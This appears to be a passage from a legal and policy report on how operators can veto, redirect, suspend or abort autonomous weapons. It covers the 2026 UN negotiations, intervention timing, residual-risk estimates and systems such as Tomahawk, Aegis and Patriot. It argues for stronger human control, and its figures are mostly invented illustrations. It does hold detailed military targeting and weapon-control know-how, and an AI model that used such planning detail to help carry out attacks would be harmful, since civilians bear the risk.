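For that situation, the United States proposed a separate measure under which people would, where feasible, "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" or watch the weapon and step in by some other means. This came closer than any measure in the December draft to covering target switching, suspension and abort, even though the United States opposed binding rules. The qualification "to the extent feasible" weakens the proposal, but it also matches the standard that IHL applies to most precautions. The United States regarded three other kinds of measure as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It considered intervention and deactivation sometimes unfeasible. Human Rights Watch's summary of the adopted report does not mention the American proposal,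 and neither does the chair's account of the 3 September revision in the United Nations transcript.

In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Russia objected to paragraphs that support intervention indirectly. It could not accept terms such as predictability and explainability without a clear account of what they meant in practice. It also wanted to remove a paragraph on national mechanisms for investigating incidents, which it regarded as interference in internal affairs. Pakistan answered that people cannot judge a weapon's expected effects unless its behaviour is predictable, and that nobody can investigate an incident without traceability. Russia's request for definitions was reasonable, and the group could have met it by defining the terms, as Russia had offered to do. Instead, the adopted report omits the terms.

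On 4 September, hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised.

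Like Türkiye, Norway, China, Bulgaria and Denmark accepted that the text need not require constant direct control. Sri Lanka came closest to the opposite view, objecting to the recognition of "indirect" control and warning against letting algorithms operate without continuous oversight. Türkiye's reading of paragraph 36(d) may have larger effects. Navigation is mostly harmless, but "self-protection" could cover anything from evading fire to attacking whatever threatens the weapon, and Türkiye did not specify how far the term extends. Its statement reflects its own understanding of the text and does not bind other governments.

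### The November 2026 Review Conference

The adopted report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could have blocked one.

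Some delegations rejected a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference compromised on "develop", its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of governmental experts now has two years to develop an instrument. According to Anews, it will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and recalled that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

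The choice of legal form will particularly affect the measures on intervention. In a political declaration, a government could treat the power to deactivate a weapon as one option among several, as Israel proposed. A binding protocol could make that power compulsory, but only for states that agreed to be bound by it.

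## Working out how much intervention an attack needs and whether it can arrive in time

The officer planning an attack has to work out whether an operator can stop a particular munition over a particular road in time. Governments have given themselves two years to develop an instrument, but nothing they have drafted so far would settle this. A sensible first step is to list the events after activation that could make the attack unlawful, then ask who could notice each one, from what information, and which command would help. The table does this for the invented munition over the road.

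| What could change | Who could notice, and from what | Command that would help |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance or civilians come close to the target | The operator, from the video feed | Abort, suspension or target switching |
| The software matches a farm vehicle to the profile of an armoured one | The operator, if the image is sharp enough | Veto, and removal from the target list |
| The crew climb out and surrender | The operator, or troops nearby | Veto or abort |
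| Families fleeing a town start to use the road | Headquarters, from reconnaissance | Smaller search area, or deactivation |
| The enemy unit withdraws and the attack loses its purpose | Headquarters, from intelligence | Changed mission limits, or deactivation |
| Jamming pushes the munition outside its search area | The operator, from position data, if the data are still correct | Deactivation or takeover |

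If nobody could notice an event, or no command would help, supervision offers no protection against it. There can be problems even in the completed rows. Headquarters may learn about the fleeing families long before they appear on the operator's screen, so the plan needs a quick way for headquarters to reach the operator. Jamming that disturbs navigation may also block the order to shut down, in which case the planner can rely only on an onboard mechanism, such as a timer. A field manual from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research could help with such lists. According to UNODA, it contains realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions about how IHL applies to them.

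The kind of information an operator has matters as much as whether they have any. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) distinguishes operators who see the target and its surroundings, in person or by video, from those who see only an abstract marker on a display such as a radar screen. An operator who sees only the marker would not learn about the ambulance.

SIPRI also cites a staffing formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke. It assigns one person to each vehicle, one to each payload and one as safety officer, because a single operator cannot effectively monitor the weapon's critical functions, surroundings and condition. One munition with one payload would need three people, and a swarm of ten such munitions would need twenty-one. An army that buys swarms to save personnel is unlikely to follow the formula, and its operators will probably notice less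 as a result.

### Intervention as risk management

McFarland offers a legal rationale for this exercise. He argues that the person responsible for a manually operated weapon mainly has to operate it correctly. An autonomous weapon's control system takes over part of the operator's role, so the person's task becomes watching for developments that would unacceptably increase the risk of a violation, and responding to them. He names three sources of risk in autonomous weapons: complex software, conditions that the developers did not plan for, and runaway failure.

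CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) reports that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and that rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lowest rate, a program as long as the F-35 fighter's, which has over 20 million lines, would contain about 2,000 errors. A munition's program may be much shorter, and many errors may be harmless. But failures can also come from unexpected interactions between parts, and testers cannot try every combination.

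Autonomous systems can fail in unforeseen conditions even when their software has no bugs. CNAS describes them as brittle, meaning that they may outperform people in normal conditions but fail badly outside them because they cannot depart from their instructions. A munition tested over dry, open ground might perform much worse over a snowy road lined with wrecks.

Runaway failure occurs when a weapon keeps making the same error and nobody can intervene. Defense One (2015) warns that a malfunctioning or hacked weapon could go on engaging targets until it ran out of ammunition or somebody destroyed it. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots, but its operators had physical access to it and could disable it to prevent more deaths. Operators can't physically reach a munition in flight, and a software "kill switch" would help only if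 the link worked and the weapon still responded to commands.

CNAS uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before an operator could correct it. It depends on how dangerous the task and surroundings are, and on how long the correction takes. Our munition has one warhead, so a runaway failure could cause only one strike. Suppose a gun can engage a new target every five seconds and its crew need twenty seconds to shut it down (both figures are invented). It could engage four more targets in that time. The crew may not have been able to prevent the first error, but they can still limit how many times the gun repeats it.

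### Matching the control to the weapon, place and task

McFarland's method leaves a lot to the planner's judgement. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) propose deciding more in advance, using "if-then" rules that tie the circumstances of an attack to one of Sharkey's five levels of control.

The "if" part of a rule covers what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of human intervention. The "what" includes whether the task is defensive, whether planners already know the targets, and whether there are people in them. The "where" includes whether civilians and friendly forces are present and how quickly the surroundings may change. The "how" covers abilities that make a weapon harder to predict or control, such as learning, swarming and loitering.

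In their example, if a weapon defends only against objects such as missiles and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a human must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it (L4). They would accept L3, where a human approves each attack, for targets that people selected during planning. The operator then only has to confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful. L3 could also suffice for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. They do not accept L4 there because somebody has to check whether the people under attack are wounded or surrendering.

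For the munition over the road, their default of L1 or L2 would require a human to choose the vehicle. The history of the British Brimstone missile suggests that armed forces sometimes reach similar conclusions. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that an earlier version, which worked only autonomously, did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let people select targets with a laser. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* also states the general principle behind such rules, that more complex environments and tasks need more direct human control.

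The rules determine who must do what, but they do not ensure that there is time to do it. An L4 weapon attacks unless somebody stops it, so if its operator can never react in time, it works like an L5 weapon, which Amoroso and Tamburrini reject. They warn that ever faster weapons would reduce supervision to a formality. Yet the weapons they accept at L4, such as the Phalanx, leave operators very little time. Their exception, like the one in the American directive, is therefore reasonable mainly because the task puts few civilians at risk.

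### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment when a command can change the outcome. CNAS attributes delays in correcting a supervised system to communications and to the time people need to understand the failure and choose a response. A planner can split this delay into stages and add up their times. The times below are invented and describe a case in which an ambulance arrives after the munition has begun its dive.

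| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The ambulance appears on the screen and draws the operator's attention | 3 s |
| Assessment | The operator recognises it and judges what it means for the attack | 8 s |
| Decision | The operator chooses to abort | 3 s |
| Transmission | The command reaches the munition | 2 s |
| Response | The munition turns far enough away to spare the ambulance | 4 s |
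| Total | | 20 s |

The munition travels at 50 metres per second. If the ambulance appears when the munition is 1,500 metres from the target, impact is 1,500 ÷ 50 = 30 seconds away. The chain takes 20 seconds, which leaves ten seconds to spare. If the ambulance appears when the munition is 600 metres away, only 12 seconds remain, and the munition hits eight seconds before it could have completed its turn. The chain can finish before impact only if the ambulance appears when the munition is more than 50 × 20 = 1,000 metres from the target.

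These calculations count the time up to impact because the chain already includes transmission and response. Strictly, the window for sending a useful command closes six seconds earlier. Measured that way, the operator in the 1,500-metre case has 24 seconds for the first three stages, which take 14, so the margin is still ten seconds. Either method works, but a specification that mixes them will count transmission and response twice or leave them out.

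The operator also has to be able to recognise the sign. If the ambulance is only a smudge on the screen until the munition is 800 metres away, the operator has 16 seconds from that point, which is too little time to complete the chain, even though the camera had the ambulance in view earlier.

A chain that takes 20 seconds on average will often take longer, so it is safer to plan around the slow end of the measured times. According to SIPRI, the delay between a user making a decision and the weapon carrying it out can range from milliseconds to minutes. With a delay of two minutes, an abort command would come too late unless the munition was more than six kilometres from its target when the operator gave the command.

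Assessment is the longest stage, but shortening it can leave operators partly guessing, as when they have three seconds to interpret a blurred vehicle. CNAS argues similarly that being able to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control", particularly for somebody who is not paying attention, while a wheel and brake in a slow car with an attentive driver may add real safety. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that designers and users may need to keep weapons at human speed. A munition that dived at 25 metres per second would double the time available at any distance, but it would also be easier to shoot down.

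Another solution is to have the munition send the operator its chosen target and keep circling for ten seconds before it dives. The operator could use that extra time to deal with anything already visible, but the delay would not help with an ambulance that arrives during the dive.

### Estimating the risk that remains

Intervention will sometimes fail even when all its steps should fit in the time available. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weapon selects a wrong target in 2% of engagements. Operators notice 70% of these errors and act in time in 80% of the cases they notice. Their command works in 95% of those they act on in time. Intervention then prevents 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.532, or about 53%, of the wrong attacks. The other 46.8% go ahead, which is about 0.94% of all engagements.

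In 10,000 such engagements, the weapon would select 200 wrong targets. Operators would notice 140 of these errors and act in time on 112, and their command would work in about 106 cases. The other 94 or so wrong attacks would go ahead: 60 because operators missed the error, 28 because they acted too late and about six because the command failed. A perfect command link would prevent about six more wrong attacks, while raising the share of errors that operators notice from 70% to 80% would prevent about fifteen.

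The percentages are conditional, so each applies only to the cases that got through the previous stage. It is easy to make mistakes when taking the figures from separate tests. The 80%, for instance, has to come from cases in which operators noticed a real error, not from drills in which they knew an error was coming.

If testers measured the 95% on weapons in good order, it may be far too high for a weapon that has just selected a wrong target, because the fault that caused the error may also stop the software from responding to commands. If the command worked in only half of the cases where a weapon had selected a wrong target, intervention would prevent 28% of the wrong attacks, and 1.44% of all engagements would still hit a wrong target.

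The estimate also covers only wrong targets, so the planner needs a separate estimate for lawful targets with an ambulance or civilians beside them. Even a rate below 1% is a concern if the army uses the weapon often. At a rate of 0.94%, the chance of at least one wrong attack in fifty independent engagements is more than one in three.

Operators also stop attacks that they should have let proceed. In the same 10,000 engagements, 9,800 targets are correct. If operators mistakenly stop 3% of those attacks (another invented figure), they stop 294 lawful attacks while preventing 106 wrong ones. Nearly three in four of the attacks they stop would then be lawful. This would happen even with fairly careful operators, because correct targets are so much more common than wrong ones.

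The harm these mistakes cause depends on the task. A munition that breaks off its attack on an armoured vehicle may be able to attack again a minute later, but a ship's gun that stops firing at an incoming missile may get no second chance, and the crew could die. Switching targets by mistake can also endanger civilians. A planner who counts only the wrong attacks that operators prevent, and not these mistakes, will therefore overestimate the value of supervision.

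### Why the law supplies no threshold

IHL sets no numerical threshold for judging the 0.94% risk. Proportionality depends on the military advantage of each attack, so the same risk might be acceptable in one attack and excessive in another. The duty to do "everything feasible", in the words of the ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), is a standard of effort, so an attack with a 0.94% risk could breach it if a simple change to the plan would halve that risk.

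*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, comes closer to a calculation. It combines the likelihood and severity of harm with the amount of risk that the international community is willing to accept. To work out that acceptable risk, it borrows a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. The formula multiplies the weapon's interference with a principle, such as distinction, by the weight of that principle. It then divides the result by the importance of the competing interest, such as national security, multiplied by that interest's weight. A high result favours protecting the principle. But the paper puts no numbers on the principles of IHL, because states have not agreed on acceptable levels of risk and any figures could seem arbitrary.

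Their caution seems right, given their own illustrative risk matrix. Its lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20%, so even the most severe harm counts as a "low" risk at a probability of 19%. The weapon in the example would get the same rating at 2% as at 0.94%, so the rating would not reflect the difference the operators made.

Their advice on evidence is more useful to a planner. They propose adjusting a probability for the strength of the knowledge behind it, so an unlikely event whose probability rests on weak evidence may rank alongside a more likely one whose probability rests on strong evidence. A 2% error rate in trials on an open range is weak evidence of the error rate on a road with trees, wrecks and civilian traffic.

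These estimates are most useful for comparing plans. If another available weapon offers the same military advantage and leaves a risk of 0.3%, the commander will struggle to justify using the one that leaves 0.94%. An operator who sees the ambulance must still judge this particular attack, whatever the average risk was before launch.

### When the window is too short

If the chain does not fit, the planner can tighten the mission limits, require approval earlier, choose another weapon or call off the attack.

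Tighter limits work by making a dangerous change less likely during the seconds when nobody can respond. With a 20-second chain, anything that first appears in the last 20 seconds before impact comes too late. If a civilian vehicle passes at random every ten minutes on average, the chance that one arrives during those 20 seconds is about 3%. If the commander restricts the mission to the hours of a night curfew, when a vehicle passes every five hours, the chance falls to about 0.1%. (These figures are invented too.)

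SIPRI lists further limits, such as narrower target profiles, lists of places that the weapon may not strike, and barriers or warnings that keep civilians away. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the system performs. SIPRI's limits replace some direct control with indirect control. How well they work depends on the knowledge behind them, since a curfew that keeps farmers off the road does not stop ambulances.

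Requiring approval earlier moves the weapon from L4 to L3. The munition finds a vehicle, keeps circling and dives only once the operator agrees. A slow assessment then delays the attack instead of letting a bad one go ahead. However, the target may drive away in the meantime, and a munition without a link cannot attack at all. Approval also goes out of date unless the operator keeps watching and can still abort. If the dive takes 30 seconds, the approval is based on a view of the road that is 30 seconds old at impact. SIPRI and Grounded Curiosity both say that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. An approval given just before the dive counts as control during use, unlike one given at the morning briefing.

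Another weapon might have a faster link, a slower approach or a smaller warhead that would spare an ambulance parked nearby. A weapon that nobody can recall may sometimes be the better choice. Suppose a crew can see the road and fire a missile that arrives in five seconds. They cannot stop it, but only five seconds pass between their last look and impact. With the munition and its 20-second chain, the operator can do nothing about a change in the last 20 seconds. If both crews check equally well, the missile is less likely to strike after a change that nobody could act on.

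Sometimes none of this helps, such as when the vehicle is on a busy road and the only weapon within reach is a munition whose link is too slow for either an approval or an abort. The planner should then wait to attack until the vehicle moves somewhere with fewer people, unless it is so dangerous that destroying it would be proportionate even with civilians close by.

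## Changing targets and mission limits during an attack

An operator who notices a problem in time does not always have to call off the attack, because some commands change what the weapon may attack while leaving it running. These commands suit problems limited to a single vehicle, one stretch of road or one type of target.

### Removing, replacing and restricting targets

The smallest change an operator can make is to deselect one target. The munition then keeps searching for others, so the operator also needs to know what it is likely to attack next. The operator can instead choose a replacement, but must then make sure that the new target is lawful.

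Reordering a weapon's target list changes only the sequence of attacks. A gun with plenty of ammunition will still fire at the last target on the list, only later. A munition with one warhead will hit the highest target on the list that it can find, so moving a vehicle down may spare it. But if the vehicles above it drive away, the munition will attack it. An operator who wants to spare a vehicle should remove it from the list.

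An operator can also mark a protected object, such as a clinic, during the flight. NATO planners already keep a no-strike list, as Sari explains, and the mark adds the clinic to the munition's own list. Marking only the building would stop the munition from aiming at the clinic, but not at a truck parked beside it. The mark therefore needs a buffer that covers the distance at which the warhead can injure people, plus an allowance for aiming error. If those were 50 and 10 metres (invented figures), the buffer would extend 60 metres from the clinic's walls. An ambulance is harder to protect this way because the mark has to move with it.

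Shrinking the permitted area or time deals with problems that the operator cannot tie to one object, such as families starting to use part of the road. The American LOCAAS, an experimental loitering weapon, shows why these limits matter. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that it could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any object that matched its target library. Tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

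An area limit should apply to the target's position as well as the munition's. Otherwise, a munition circling inside the permitted area could strike a truck outside it. The software should check the limit again during the dive, in case the truck has left the area.

Removing a whole target class is quick and makes sense when, for example, refugees begin to travel in trucks. However, it relies on the software classifying objects correctly. If the operator removes "trucks" but the software mistakes a truck for an armoured vehicle, the munition may still attack it.

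Finally, the operator can let the weapon keep searching but allow it to fire only with approval, which moves it from L4 to L3 on Sharkey's scale. This is the most useful restriction when the operator knows that something has changed but not which objects it affects. But it gives the operator more work, and the weapon must hold its fire if the link fails while it is waiting for approval.

### What the Tomahawk, Aegis and Patriot can do

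The Tomahawk, an American cruise missile for attacking targets on land, is a clear example of a weapon that can switch targets in flight. The Block IV version entered service in 2004. According to *Tomahawk*, published by the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), controllers can use a two-way satellite link to redirect the missile to any of 15 alternate targets programmed before launch or to any other GPS coordinates. The missile can circle over an area while it waits for a target, and its camera can send back information about damage. The newer Block V can also receive target updates in flight.

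This flexibility is valuable because the missile may fly for a long time. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) gives the missile's range as about 1,600 kilometres, a flight of nearly two hours at high subsonic speed. Defense Update's *Tomahawk Block IV Tactical Cruise Missile (TLAM)* describes a "strike controller" who sends the missile to an alternate or new target.

Planners can check the 15 alternate targets before launch, and then need only confirm that nothing important has changed. If the missile is given new coordinates instead, someone may have to do all the checking during the flight. Coordinates also identify a place, so if the target is a truck that drives away, the missile will strike where it was.

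People choose each of the Block IV Tomahawk's targets, so it resembles an autonomous weapon but is not one. An earlier anti-ship version searched for targets itself. A crew fired it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship, and if it found nothing there, it began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached since launch. According to Work, this version was an autonomous weapon. The Navy retired it without ever using it in combat. The Navy's 2021 description mentions a planned maritime version of Block V with a seeker. A seeker alone would not make that version autonomous, since a missile can use one to home in on a ship that a person has chosen.

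Aegis, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles, can choose targets itself. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a centralised, automated system that covers the whole process "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Operators control it partly through "doctrine statements", which are rules for what the software does automatically with targets that meet certain conditions. A hypothetical statement might permit automatic fire at anything approaching from the north at low altitude and missile speed. If a friendly aircraft were about to fly through that sector, the operator could narrow or withdraw the statement, which would change the mission limits without switching off the radar or the ship's other defences.

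Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has two operating modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

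Patriot's automatic mode, which Hawley calls mostly "all-or-none", gives operators few ways to adjust how the system chooses and engages targets. Its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where fewer objects could be mistaken for targets. The lower airspace that Patriot defends contains many more ambiguous objects, and the Army originally instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews later had a reason to use it against ballistic missiles, because those engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct each step.

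In 2003, after Patriot missiles shot down a British aircraft, commanders kept the Patriot system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to get a second look at each target. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This worked as an indirect form of approval, but it used a control that crews also needed for ordinary preparations.

According to Work, Aegis and Patriot are supervised autonomous weapons that can revert quickly to human control. He considers this especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also counts both among the systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. Both choose targets themselves only in their automatic modes. When Patriot waits for approval, the operator decides whether to attack.

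None of the three systems is a full precedent for the munition over the road. The Tomahawk can be given a new target in flight but does not find its own. Aegis and Patriot find their own targets, but these are mostly aircraft and missiles, which are much easier to tell apart from civilian objects than a military truck is from a civilian one. A munition that searches for trucks and can be given a new target in flight would combine both abilities in a place where mistakes are more likely to kill civilians.

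### Why approval does not carry over to a new target

Removing a target is legally the simplest change. If an attack on a vehicle would cause excessive civilian harm, taking the vehicle off the target list prevents the violation. The operator does not need to be certain, because IHL never requires anyone to attack a particular vehicle. If the removal is a mistake, the army may lose an advantage, but the mistake does not make an attack on that vehicle unlawful after the fact. Nor does it put anyone new in danger, provided that the munition does not then move on to a target where the harm would be worse.

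Choosing a new target is a new targeting decision. Sari argues that verification applies to the specific object. Checks on the first truck therefore establish nothing about the second. If the operator names the second truck, the weapon is no longer choosing its own target, and a person must verify that truck before ordering the attack. If the operator only removes the first truck as a target and the software finds the replacement, the software does some of the verification, and the army must have good reason to rely on it.

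Even if the commander has already approved supply trucks as a class, the duty remains to do everything feasible to verify that this truck belongs to the class. Lawyers disagree about a similar question. Bruun and colleagues report that some read the term "specific military objective", in the rule against indiscriminate attacks, as covering a class of targets, while others insist that it means one particular target. The duty to verify is separate from that rule, so it would apply even if the term covers a class.

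Heavy military traffic on the road is not enough to make an attack lawful either. Sari cites the *Dragomir Milošević* case, in which the appeals judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. They required assessing who was the target in each incident.

The proportionality assessment also has to start again, because switching targets can change both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage. The second truck may have more or fewer civilians around it, and it may be worth less to the enemy. The advantage of destroying a truck full of rockets cannot justify the harm from destroying an empty one.

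A new target may require a new warning too, because a warning to people near the first truck does not help people near the second. When the truck is moving, circumstances will often not permit a warning, because there may be no time to give one or it may let the truck escape. A stricter rule protects the clinic. Under Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, a civilian medical unit used for acts harmful to the enemy loses its protection only after a warning has gone unheeded. An operator who sees fighters using the clinic therefore cannot treat it like other replacement targets.

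If headquarters has already examined the second truck and kept the information up to date, the operator may only need to confirm that the vehicle on the screen is the one headquarters approved. For unexpected targets, NATO uses a quicker process called dynamic targeting. Staff still locate and track the object, assess whether an attack would be lawful and estimate the harm to civilians, often within a single team. The commander with authority to engage must then approve the attack on that object. A touchscreen that lets an operator select any vehicle could therefore let the operator switch targets without the authority to do so.

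The legal duties can still apply to the operator personally. Sari quotes the British manual, which extends responsibility for precautions to anyone with "any discretion" in how to carry out the attack, and that clearly includes an operator who can choose between two trucks.

### Two trucks and four seconds

A hypothetical case illustrates these rules. A munition is searching for trucks that supply a rocket battery. It selects truck A, which a reconnaissance drone filmed being loaded with rockets an hour ago and has followed since. Truck A then stops forty metres from a clinic with patients queuing outside, and the operator rightly concludes that a strike would cause excessive harm.

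A second truck, B, is visible at the edge of the picture for four seconds before it disappears behind some trees. It has the same canvas cover as truck A. The software predicts where it will reappear, so the operator can still select it with one tap. The munition would strike about twenty seconds later.

Four seconds are enough to see that B is a truck with a canvas cover and which way it is going, but not what it carries or who is inside. The evidence against A, which was the film of the rockets and the unbroken observation afterwards, does not concern B. An ordinary truck is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. Having a canvas cover like A's does not establish that B meets either condition.

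B's surroundings are also a problem, because at 15 metres per second B will travel 300 metres before the munition arrives. If the camera showed only 120 metres of road, the strike will happen at a place the operator has not seen, where there might be another clinic.

Armies differ on how certain the operator must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, the British manual gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial", while Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the risk of misidentification. B would probably fail all of these tests on a road that civilians use, because farmers also cover their trucks with canvas.

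Other evidence could change the answer. If B launched a rocket during those four seconds, the operator would have little doubt about its status. If a second drone had followed B from the same depot, the operator would mainly need to confirm that the truck on the screen was the one it had followed. The legal test covers all the information reasonably available to the attackers, so a brief view can be enough when combined with earlier observations. The operator would still have to find out what lay further along the road.

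A person can choose the wrong target. Work cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentified targets. Human operators made most of those errors. An operator who has just lost a valuable target may be especially keen to find another.

Pausing is the better choice in this case. The operator tells the munition to keep circling and to attack nothing without approval. Without the second instruction, the munition could stop pursuing A and select B by itself. During the pause, A may drive away from the clinic. The drone's record would still support treating A as a military target, provided that the drone had not lost track of the truck or missed an unloading. A strike on an empty stretch of road might be proportionate, so the attack that the operator had to reject a few minutes earlier could become lawful.

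A pause also has drawbacks. If headquarters needs three minutes to check B, the truck could travel 2.7 kilometres in that time. The munition flies at 50 metres per second and could keep up, but its camera would lose sight of A and the clinic. The munition can follow B if the drone stays with A, but without the drone the operator has to choose which truck to watch. Fuel and the risk of being shot down also limit how long the munition can wait.

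Cancelling the attack makes sense if the munition is running out of fuel, if its link is too poor for the operator to give approval, or if the operator cannot stop it from returning to A. Cancelling means attacking neither truck, but it requires no further judgement about either. If the interface has no pause button and offers only a switch to B or complete cancellation, the operator should cancel, because the evidence against B is still too weak to justify the switch.

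### How a change can go wrong

A command to change targets can fail even when the operator's decision was sound. The table gives invented examples of these failures from the same case, each with the sign that should alert the operator.

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong track | The operator means to select B but taps a bus travelling behind it | The position or image in the confirmation does not match the intended truck |
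| Rejected target comes back | A passes behind a building, and the software treats it as a new object when it reappears | A "new" target appears at or near A's last position, with a similar size and speed |
| Unexpected replacement | The operator removes A, and the munition selects a truck that nobody has discussed | The munition turns, or its target marker moves, towards an object that the operator did not name |
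| Stale data | B's reported position is ten seconds old, so B is 150 metres further on | The time stamp lags, or the live picture shows nothing at the marked position |
| Conflicting commands | The operator removes A while headquarters sends a list that puts A first | A disappears from the list and returns, or two screens show different targets |

The rejected target can come back because many systems give each object they follow a track number. If the software attaches the operator's refusal to that number, the refusal may disappear when the software loses the truck and assigns it a new number. A more reliable design would also record the truck's appearance and last position, and ask for approval before attacking anything similar nearby. This would sometimes protect a different truck that the army could lawfully attack, but the operator could then approve the attack. The operator can also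 mark the clinic and its surroundings as off limits, which works even if the software fails to recognise A.

After an operator removes a target, the weapon should not attack until the operator approves the next one, so that it does not choose an unexpected replacement. Armies may already have to decide whether some weapons can switch targets without approval. Sari reports the manufacturer's account of the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition. The operator assigns each bomb a target before release. If the bomb cannot find that target, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may attack another object. The manufacturer has mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible addition. An army that buys this feature should decide beforehand whether a bomb that cannot find its target should look for another or not attack at all.

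Old data are harder to notice when the picture looks normal. A frozen image of an empty road is more dangerous than a blank screen because the operator may believe the road is still empty. The display should show the age of the picture and the age of the target's position separately, since one can be current while the other is old. The software could block a switch to a moving truck if the truck's position was more than a few seconds out of date.

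Everyone involved needs to know before the flight which command applies if two conflict. It is safer to follow the more restrictive command until the person in charge resolves the conflict. Obeying the latest command would be simpler, but a delayed message from headquarters could then restore a target that the operator had just removed after seeing the clinic. Ship defence may need a different rule, because a mistaken restriction could leave the crew exposed to an incoming missile.

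Even a single command can fail if the person giving it misunderstands its effect. Hawley recounts that a Patriot officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order set off an engagement that destroyed an American F-18. To reveal the mistake, a confirmation would have needed to state that the launchers would now fire automatically, rather than only repeat the order.

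## Stopping an attack and switching the weapon off

Sometimes no change of target or search area will make an attack acceptable, and the operator has to stop it. The operator can do this in several ways, which differ in when they take effect and what they leave behind.

| Act | When it takes effect | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Before the weapon fires or commits | An armed weapon that goes on searching |
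| Suspension | Before or during an engagement | An armed weapon that can resume the same attack |
| Abort | After the weapon has fired or begun its dive | A munition that is still moving and may still be armed |
| Deactivation | Whenever the weapon receives the command or a built-in mechanism triggers it | A weapon that cannot attack but still contains explosive |
| Self-destruction | On command or automatically | Fragments, and an intact warhead if the mechanism fails |

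Naval gunners have separate orders for some of these acts. FAS's *Gunnery Officer*, a set of US Navy course notes, describes three. On "hold fire", the crew do not open fire, or they stop if they have started, but they keep the firing solution (the calculated aim). Officers give this order when they are unsure what the target is. On "check fire", the crew stop firing but keep tracking and aiming so that they can resume on the order "commence fire". On "cease fire", the crew stop firing and drop the firing solution but keep tracking.

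Check fire therefore suspends an attack, while cease fire is closer to aborting it. A designer who provides a single "stop" button has to choose between them. If the button works like check fire, the gun stays aimed and ready to resume even when the operator meant to end the attack. An operator who only wanted a moment to identify an aircraft would lose the aim if the button worked like cease fire.

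How an operator stops the Phalanx from firing depends on its mode. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and recommends firing, but the operator has to fire the gun, so doing nothing prevents the attack. In automatic mode, the operator can disengage a target with a manual override, which stops the gun but not bullets already fired.

### Which command meets which duty

Firlej and Taeihagh describe the power to override a weapon as an insurance policy for emergencies. They found that the 2012 edition of the American directive gave operators no specific guidance on how to use this power. Such guidance could start from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, because different reasons for stopping call for different commands.

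If the target turns out to be a civilian object, such as a farm vehicle, the operator should veto or abort the attack and remove the vehicle from the target list. Suspending the attack is not enough, because waiting does not turn the vehicle into a military objective. The same normally applies to a target with special protection, such as an ambulance that the software has mistaken for a troop carrier.

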